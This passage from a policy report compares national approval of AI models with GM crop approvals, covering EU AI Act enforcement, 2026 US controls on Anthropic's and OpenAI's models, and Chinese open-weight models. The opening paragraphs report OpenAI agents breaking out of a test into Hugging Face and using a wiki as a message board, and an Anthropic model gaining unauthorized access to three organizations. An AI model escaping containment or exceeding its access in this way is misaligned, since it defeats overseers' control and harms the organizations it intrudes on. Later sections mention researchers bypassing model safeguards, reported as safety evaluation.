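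In July, OpenAI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used an Austrian wiki as a message board. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could use its new powers to "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" if necessary. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. On 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

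In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog summarizing a Euronews report. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it (Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026)).

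By late November the Commission was asking both companies for further information on how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had done damage, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which campaign groups and researchers urged EU leaders to enforce the Act fully and to follow the Commission's information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The letter suggests that the Commission had not yet taken those steps.

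The AI Office is also small for the job. Soares puts its staff at 145, of whom 34 work on compliance and 38 on AI safety. If models needed approval before launch, so few reviewers would probably create a queue. Under the AI Act, the office is more likely to examine only a few models closely.

It is too early to tell whether enforcement has changed when companies launch. GovAI's data end in May 2026, and in September the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

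### How much the delays mattered

A 71-day delay is short compared with the more than four years China took to approve the crop trait MIR162, but AI models go out of date much faster than crop traits. According to Green's *The Governance Crisis*, four companies each released what they called their most powerful model within a 25-day period in late 2025. If a model stayed among the best for six months, for example, a user who got it 71 days late would miss about 39% of that time, while a four-year delay uses up 20% of a 20-year patent on a crop trait.

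Missing part of a model's best months does little harm if another model nearly as good is available. GovAI checked this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by overall ability. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model, and the EU waited only for the web app of one, Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic opened its programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model, in the EU and the United States at the same time, so European developers could build the model into their products from the first day. People who could not program could use one of those products or a rival chatbot.

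These alternatives are less useful if the same legal doubt affects every supplier. In 2024, a European who wanted a video generator or a voice assistant could find that several companies had held theirs back for similar reasons. The programming interface does not help if the company has withheld the model itself, as Meta did with Llama 4. Because Llama is an open-weight model, individuals could probably still find a copy, but a company that respects the licence could not build a business on it.

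GovAI's figures may also miss some of the harm. They cover four large American companies that can afford lawyers, but Arnal thinks legal uncertainty does more damage to start-ups, which have fewer resources to interpret the law or fight a regulator in court. If that uncertainty leads a start-up to drop a product, there is no American release to compare with, so no delay can be measured.

Europeans got some concessions in return for waiting. Facebook and Instagram users in the UK got a simpler way to keep their posts out of Meta's training data, and CEPA reports that Google agreed to more transparency and stronger user protections in Europe. Vera Jourová, the European commissioner who led work on the GDPR, accepted that new products might arrive "one, two months, half a year later than somewhere else". For text chatbots the wait was usually no longer than that, and often there was none. It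 was longer for voice and video, and for anyone who depended on Meta's models.

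## The US controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026

Companies delayed some AI models in Europe because they feared regulators there. In June 2026, however, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone for about 19 days. The White House also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at first. Both steps came within a month of an executive order that disclaims any power to license AI models.

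| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them down |
| 23 June | Legion, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organizations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to selected customers |
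| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 9 July | Date set for the general launch of GPT-5.6 |
| 1 August | The White House completes its review framework, by its own account |

The dates for Anthropic's models come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and match a notice the company later wrote for its models, which Willison (2026) reproduced. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work under Project Glasswing. Some accounts confuse Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview, an earlier model from April that the June order did not cover.

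### What the executive order allows

On 21 May, Trump had refused to sign an earlier version of the order. According to PBS News, he did not want to do anything that might get in the way of the American lead in AI. The law firm Fenwick notes that the proposed review period shrank from 90 days to 30 before he signed.

Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. Fenwick points out that the total delay can be longer than 30 days, because the public usually gets a model after the partners do. The test measures only cyber capabilities, so a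 model would not be covered for being dangerous in other ways, such as through its knowledge of biology.

All of this is voluntary. The order says that nothing in its section on model releases authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot use that section to create a licence, but a later clause expressly preserves their powers under other laws. Another clause makes the order unenforceable against the government in court. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration used export-control law to impose the kind of mandatory requirement that the section did not authorize.

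### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the government ordering it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

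The directive took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it protected itself by disabling both models for all users. Blocking requests by location would not have helped, because users may be outside their own country, such as a Canadian in California or an American in Toronto. Anthropic was in the same position as a grain elevator operator who receives two kinds of maize and cannot tell the kernels apart.

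Export controls normally restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply them to the mere use of an AI model. It also says the order required Anthropic to get American approval before foreign nationals could use the models, which makes the order a licence requirement for foreign users.

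The legal basis is uncertain because the government did not publish the order. Just Security, a legal site, inferred from press reports that it rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A Harvard Law Review blog essay names two provisions that the Commerce Department cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. That regulation fits poorly, since the order also covered Canadians and Germans. The other is a clause of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which fits better. The essay adds that Anthropic had a plausible defence because the regulations exempt some widely distributed software.

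Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of going to court. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a post, reported by Fortune (2026), that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

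By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, according to the company, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also rejects harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster warnings about new weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments continued existing work between the two. The executive order requires none of them, but Anthropic had little bargaining power while its main product was switched off.

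### OpenAI's limited launch

On 25 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners before any wider release. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. This was a request, whereas the Commerce Department had given Anthropic an order.

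OpenAI began the preview the next day. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organizations got access, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration would approve customers case by case. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) and objected to making it the "long-term default".

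The preview covered three models. Sol was the most capable, but OpenAI rated it below the "critical" level of cyber risk in its safety policy. Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, and Luna was the cheapest of the three. OpenAI held back all of them, so customers also waited for a model that was cheaper and not obviously more dangerous.

The White House cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). OpenAI set the general release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

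### A framework that companies had to memorize

The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review, and they finished on the last day, 1 August. On 4 August White House staff presented the framework to invited companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, the companies had seen and marked up a draft, but staff did not let them scan or photograph the final text, so they were working largely from memory.

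Most of what outsiders know comes from people who were briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports these terms:

- A covered model is closed, meaning that its developer does not publish the weights, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. The text does not clearly define the last two conditions.
- The government reviews the model for 30 days before release. It keeps the model in a high-security environment, and detailed logs record who uses it.
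- Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge.
- Nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release instead of early versions. That makes the tests more relevant to what customers will use but leaves less time to fix a problem without postponing the launch.

The vague definition gives the government wide discretion. One person familiar with the framework summarized it to Axios as the government telling developers "you know what I mean". In September, companies were still unsure how to start a review or which officials would see their models. The framework also had no process for reporting incidents to the public, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

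Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. It also sought the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Two weeks later the government released 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly" in the judgment of Marcus (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later refused to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group. No public text of the framework is known as of December 2026.

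The federal testing centre, which by November was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has also become less open. It belongs to the Commerce Department, but a White House office had asked the centre's officials to report to that office informally, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. If its scientists disagreed with a White House decision about a model, the public would probably not find out.

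### Customers, foreign staff and allied defenders

Anthropic had shut Fable 5 down for everyone, so foreign customers lost it for as long as American ones did. For most of them the loss was modest, because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models still worked. If a model stays among the best for six months, as in the earlier example, 19 days is about 10% of that time and OpenAI's 13 days about 7%. A full 30-day review would take up 16%, and the 90 days first proposed would have taken up almost half.

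Averages don't show how the controls affected customers who had built a product on the model. Legion, a start-up in San Jose, makes software that drafts court documents, and it employs Canadians who work from Canada. TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government for cutting off* reports Legion's claim that each day without Fable 5 made it less able to survive. Legion had a contract to use the model and argued that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling on the company's arguments is known.

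The maize growers who lost money over Viptera sued Syngenta for selling too early, because they had little recourse against China. Legion sued the US government, which had closed the market, because Anthropic had only obeyed an order. A Canadian or German customer could have suffered the same loss, but would have had to challenge a US national security decision in US courts.

The directive also covered internal deployment, since it barred Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have helped build the models, from using them in their work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Such checks would burden any company with an international staff, even one that never sells a model abroad.

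Allied countries' cyber defenders had more to lose than ordinary customers, because Mythos 5 was made for them. Anthropic says it finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet the directive made no exception for allies. American organizations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating access on 30 June for foreign partners in Project Glasswing, who had to defend the same widely used software.

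The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 by September, so at least some foreign access followed. But the August framework did not settle whether foreign governments can count as trusted partners, and the White House did not show it to allies outside the process (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). An ally that wants early access to the next model does not know whom to ask or what conditions it must meet.

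### The case for acting quickly

A model that is good at finding software flaws can help an attacker within hours of its release, while Congress may take years to pass a law. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are hosted, the government could also easily reverse a mistaken restriction by letting Anthropic switch them back on. TechSpot reported that the administration also wanted a staggered release of GPT-5.6 so that American intelligence agencies could identify threats before hostile governments and criminals got the model.

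These arguments are fairly convincing for the GPT-5.6 preview, which was short and did not affect existing products. They are less convincing for the directive of 12 June. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that they could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. If that is right, an attacker lost very little when Fable 5 went offline. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government may have had intelligence it could not share. But officials published no evidence, and Anthropic reports that the federal testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

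Nationality was also a poor way to sort dangerous users from safe ones. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a hospital's security team in Denmark would have lost access. The order was most likely based on nationality because export-control law gives the Commerce Department power over foreigners' access to technology, and no statute let it suspend a risky model for everybody.

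Anthropic objected mainly to the standard, arguing that no provider can currently make a model completely resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards, so an order based on one narrow weakness could stop every new frontier model. Zero tolerance for traces of GM crops caused a similar problem, which the EU eased in animal feed with its 0.1% limit. Anthropic and several other companies have proposed a scale that would rate a weakness by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. A government could then intervene only above a set level, though the companies that sell the models should not choose that level alone.

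### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the August framework was a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Conner had reached a similar view. The White House can answer that the order rules out licences and that a company can launch without a review.

That freedom to refuse may be limited in practice. Fenwick notes that the federal government buys AI services, which gives it influence over companies that want contracts. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a person familiar with the August discussions who said that companies cooperate to stay in the government's "good graces". OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had shown that it could take a competitor's best models off the market in an evening, and could reasonably have feared the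 same treatment if it refused.

For those 13 days, GPT-5.6 was in effect subject to pre-deployment authorization. OpenAI wanted a broad launch, waited at the government's request and went ahead once the White House cleared it. Fable 5, by contrast, was already on the market. The government withdrew it by directive, much as the European Commission can under the AI Act, and Anthropic then needed the government's approval to bring it back.

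The evidence for the period since August is weaker. By early September OpenAI had released Astra, its first model to reach the company's highest level of cyber risk, so reaching that level did not prevent a release. No company is known to have refused a review, and nobody outside the process knows whether the government has asked for changes or longer delays. A leading developer launching without a review and facing no consequences would be good evidence that the framework is voluntary in practice. Until that happens, little can be inferred from the framework's legal status about how companies experience it.

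Critics disagree about the remedy. Thierer objects to the burden of the reviews as well as the secrecy. Fortune (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, complains that only technology companies know what is in the rulebook. A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a clear and transparent statute. In June it complained about the process because it had received a letter without detailed reasons and had no published standard to meet.

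### Secret rules and smaller companies

Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy helps the large companies that have read the framework. They know roughly what officials will ask for and can prepare their tests in advance. Smaller developers have to guess, and developers of open models were largely left out of the August preview. Semafor reports that companies that missed the briefing may not volunteer for a review because they know too little about it.

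Many small companies avoid this disadvantage because their systems are less advanced and the framework will probably never cover them. They can launch whenever they like, while their larger competitors wait up to 30 days. Secrecy most harms a company about to reach the frontier with a closed model. It may not know it has crossed the threshold until an official calls, and its investors cannot estimate how long a launch might take.

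Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the NSA's hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But that reason does not apply to the deadline for a decision, the office that receives applications or the way to appeal. Crop regulators publish that kind of information. Syngenta could not control how long China took to decide on MIR162, but it knew that it had to apply and where.

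### When the exporting country closes the gate

In most of the crop disputes, the exporting country approved a trait first and the importing country refused it. In June 2026, by contrast, the exporting country, the United States, cut off the supply of Fable 5, which was on sale around the world. No foreign government is known to have objected to the model.

China and the EU restricted grain because of what it might contain or because blocking it suited their farm policies, whereas the United States restricted a model because of what its buyers might do with it. A foreign safety approval would not have helped Anthropic, because the Commerce Department was not worried about whether the model was safe for foreign users.

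Importing countries also had fewer ways to respond than with crops. When maize dust held up soybean cargoes in 2009, the European Commission ended the problem by approving the two maize events. No government outside the United States could do the same for Fable 5. Other governments could ask Washington for an exception, wait, or let their companies find another supplier. Some customers turned to Chinese models. The nearest crop precedent is HB4 wheat, which Argentina held back to protect sales to Brazil, but Brazil could end that restriction by approving the wheat.

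The June shutdown hurt Americans too, which gave companies such as Legion a reason to fight it at home. If developers learn to verify nationality, a future directive could cut off only foreign users, who would then have fewer allies in Washington.

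## Chinese open-weight models and the limits of national approval

The US government could take Fable 5 offline in an evening because the model ran on Anthropic's servers. No government can do that to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Most of the best open-weight models come from China, where companies need state permission to offer a chatbot to the public, yet these companies have been publishing their models' weights worldwide without any foreign review.

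### What China tests before a service opens

A company must file a generative AI service with China's internet regulator if the service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. The company needs two filings, one for the algorithm with the national regulator and one for the service with the regulator's provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers writing in *Cybersecurity 2026*. An app that only calls a model someone else has filed needs just a local registration, according to Digital Policy Alert.

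The tests follow a national standard in force since November 2025, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Its main requirements are:

- The developer samples every source of training data and may not use a source if more than 5% of it is illegal or "unhealthy".
- The developer filters all data before training and gets people's consent to use their personal information.
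- At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must contain none of 31 listed risks.
- The service must refuse obviously extreme questions and attempts to draw out illegal content, but answer everything else.

The 90% rule applies to the model's raw answers, so a company can add filters to catch some of the rest.

The system covers politics as well as safety. Whether a company must file depends on its service's power to influence the public. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) describes the rules for services hosted in China as unusually well developed on political censorship and monitoring. A model can therefore fail in China because of political answers that a regulator in Brussels would not treat as a safety problem. Three leading developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, helped draft the standard. CSET doubts that the regulator can enforce the standard's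 strictest provisions while companies compete so hard and update their models so often.

China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reports that 346 services had passed by March 2025, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of that year. The total had reached 868 by the end of April 2026, based on Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, which reports 796 in February and another 72 added in March and April.

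Officials in Beijing, where companies had filed 216 models by February, say they have cut the average filing time to two months (*The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). They were advertising their own service, and other provinces may be slower. Even so, two months is far shorter than the more than four years China took to approve the maize event MIR162.

Many products also reach users without complying. In July 2026 the regulator said it had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of an enforcement campaign, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

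ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not officially available in mainland China. The filing system is only one reason, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer them there anyway. Nobody can tell how many foreign models would pass the tests if their developers applied.

### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

DeepSeek became known abroad in January 2025, when it released a capable reasoning model and published the weights. By the end of March it had completed its filing in China. Users could use DeepSeek's app or website, which sent their messages to the company, or download the weights and run the model themselves.

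*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that Italy's data-protection authority blocked the app within 72 hours, and counts investigations in 13 jurisdictions. The Italian authority acted only against the app, so anyone could still download the weights from Hugging Face.

Italy's block on the DeepSeek app made sense as a privacy measure. A company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers sends nothing back to DeepSeek, so the main privacy objection doesn't apply. But blocking the app does very little for a government that wants to keep out the model's capabilities.

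Other companies also run the weights as a paid service. Epoch AI, a research group, lists a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 served by the American company Fireworks, and versions of models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot served by Together, another American host. A business in Milan could use one of these without dealing with a Chinese company. Hosts and customers can also modify the models, including by training them to stop refusing dangerous requests.

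Most users depend on such hosts because, as Webster notes, the largest models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. The illegal soybeans in Brazil were different because any smallholder could multiply them. A regulator that cannot enforce its rules against DeepSeek can still enforce them against a host with offices and customers in its country.

CEPS wants Europe to use that leverage by placing duties on the platforms that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. The EU's AI Act already applies in full to an open model that poses systemic risk, and it requires a foreign developer to appoint a representative in the EU, but that helps little once copies circulate without the developer's involvement. CEPS concedes that people can also share the weights through mirror sites and torrents. Duties on platforms would therefore mostly affect businesses that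 want a lawful supplier, and a criminal group could still get a copy.

### How many months open models trail

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day it took the best open model then available, as ranked by the Epoch Capabilities Index, and worked out

gap = today's date − the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that open model

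To decide what was "significantly better", Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results. An open model counted as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This standard is generous, and the average gap grows to six months if the open model's actual score has to be higher.

Open models may lag behind the leading ones by even more than six months. They tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. Leading companies also do not release some of their best models, so the index cannot include them.

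In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which directly compared models' hacking ability. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and also tested it in simulated company networks. Breaking through one of these networks requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. In the networks, it matched one from almost seven months earlier, though AISI trusts that result less because it had fewer networks than tasks.

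The American government's testing centre, CAISI, also found that GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older in hacking ability, but GPT-5.2, a model six months older, in overall ability. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models on an Epoch AI index of hacking ability.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) is the newest measurement. It reports that Moonshot's model did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model completed the hardest network. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

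| Source and date | What it compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability | 4–7 |
| CAISI, 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 in simulated networks | About 5 |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability through most of 2025, so open models have gained ground since then. But Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general ability rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*).

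A large gap in scores can also close quickly. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test, while top American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3's successor caught up with June's Mythos 5 within about four months.

### When a delay lasts longer than the gap

Suppose one country's review delays a hosted model by D months, and an equally capable open model appears G months after the hosted model's launch elsewhere. Then

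time without any comparable model = the smaller of D and G

time with only the open model = D − G, or zero if D is smaller

The table uses a gap of five months for illustration.

| Delay | Without any comparable model | With only the open model |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days, as with Fable 5 in June | 19 days | None |
| 30 days, a full White House review | 30 days | None |
| 3 months | 3 months | None |
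| 6 months | 5 months | 1 month |
| 12 months | 5 months | 7 months |

If the delay is shorter than the gap, the country's users lose part of the lead the hosted model would have given them. If the delay is longer, they can get similar abilities from an open model that has not passed the review. The government could demand a review of that model too, but could enforce this only against hosts and businesses. Every delay of the hosted models described so far in 2026 was well below five months. A review as slow as China's review of MIR162 would last about eleven times as long as the gap.

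The calculation is simplest when only one country delays the model. If a review postpones the launch everywhere, Chinese developers who learn from the hosted model's answers may also need longer to catch up. A review can be useful even if it uses up most of the gap. AISI treats the gap as preparation time, in which network defenders can use the best closed model before attackers get an equal one without safeguards. A government can preserve that time by delaying the public launch while giving defenders early access, but the directive of 12 June took the model away from defenders as well.

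### Whether customers switched after June

The American controls gave foreign customers a reason to look for a supplier that Washington could not cut off, and some turned to Chinese models while Fable 5 was offline. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, warned that each unpredictable pause could push companies and governments towards Chinese technology. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes Chinese models as a supply that American export controls cannot reach. Neither source gives figures for how many customers switched, so it is harder to establish how widespread the switch was.

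Good usage data would show the share of requests going to Chinese models before 12 June, during the shutdown and after 1 July. The cause of any change would still be uncertain, because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the shutdown began. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the model rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at carrying out tasks on its own and cost roughly half as much to run. A customer who adopted it that week may have feared another shutdown or wanted to save money. If many of the new users left in July, when Fable 5 came back, that would suggest they had switched because of the shutdown.

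At least one case of use is documented. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But that was in July, after the controls had ended, so it is weak evidence that the controls made customers switch.

Chinese models were already attracting customers with their lower prices before June. Williams (2026) argues in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. If so, the controls probably sped up a change that had begun for other reasons.

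### Beijing's control over what leaves China

The supply of Chinese weights depends on the Chinese government, which has so far mostly let companies publish them. Webster thinks Beijing could stop this whenever it wanted, and lists the ways China benefits from allowing it. Foreign developers build on Chinese technology and may buy Chinese cloud services. Publishing weights helps start-ups attract investors and staff. It also lets others run the models, which helps because China is short of advanced chips and its companies struggle to serve all their users themselves. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies' prices.

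In July 2026 the Chinese government talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's top AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On 17 July President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI, but also for "security and controllability". Webster took the speech as a sign that the government had not decided how to balance the two. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests might lead to a ban, but doubted that fear of dissidents would, since the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need.

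In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, but companies would face more oversight when they transfer the technology or install it on foreign servers (*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026)). On 22 October an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times opinion article, concludes that Beijing is still letting models out while making clear that it can stop them.

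The American controls of June restricted foreigners' use of two hosted models, and the White House framework of August does not restrict open models. The US government tests Chinese open models and publishes the results, but it cannot make Z.ai or Moonshot delay a release. China's government is the only one that can hold back the best open weights before publication, and if it adopts its proposal, it will have a formal procedure for doing so. It may use that procedure for reasons that have little to do with the safety of people abroad.

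### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open weights point out that a provider cannot change or withdraw a model that runs on the customer's own machines. Legion, the American start-up that sued over the June shutdown, would not have lost an open model. Customers can also keep their data private, adapt the model and save money. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that once a defence stops one attack, it can protect against millions more.

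Opponents stress that publication is permanent. A developer who finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can add a filter or ban a user, but cannot do either for downloaded copies. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques all failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and they acknowledge that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3 too.

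Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 can turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users receive the update. Henry Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, told The Next Web that attackers adapt faster than defenders because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

A wave of serious software flaws came to light in October 2026, leading Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, to reconsider his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He described the wave as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize, but he also saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. The wave does not settle the dispute, because closed models also find flaws, and people who report flaws are often trying to get them fixed.

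Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, then published them under a licence with very few restrictions (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Two weeks is long enough to find some serious problems, but it is a short time to repair software that millions of people use. A longer wait would make sense for the few open models that set a new high in hacking ability, since publication cannot be undone. For weaker models, a longer wait would harm users more than it protects them, because attackers could already download something as good.

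## What the cases share, where they differ, and what follows for safety

National approval protects people only if a government can keep a product out or withdraw it. A government's ability to do so differs greatly among grain, hosted AI models and open-weight models.

| | Grain with an unapproved event | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can users copy it? | Yes for soybeans; for hybrids, only skilled seed producers can | No, unless someone steals the weights | Yes, without limit |
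| Can anyone recall it? | Slowly and incompletely | Yes, within hours | No |
| Can an inspector detect it? | Yes, down to the laboratory's limit | Yes, with the provider's help | Often not, if it runs on private machines |
| Can a country block it at the border? | Yes, at the port | Yes, by ordering the provider to cut off users | No, but it can act against hosts and businesses |
| How fast does a better product replace it? | Over years | Within months | Within months |
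| Who loses from a delay? | Farmers, traders and buyers of feed | The developer and its customers | Mainly businesses that want a lawful supplier |
| Does harm cross borders? | Mostly with the seed or the cargo | Yes, over the internet | Yes, over the internet |

### Which lessons from crops apply

For hosted models, the crop cases are most useful as evidence of how separate national decisions affect a developer. A developer that faces several regulators has to satisfy each one's tests. It may also hold back a product where no law requires it to, as Monsanto did while it waited for China and Meta did in Europe. However, one slow country usually cannot delay the launch elsewhere, and the rules on trace amounts of unapproved crops do not apply to hosted models.

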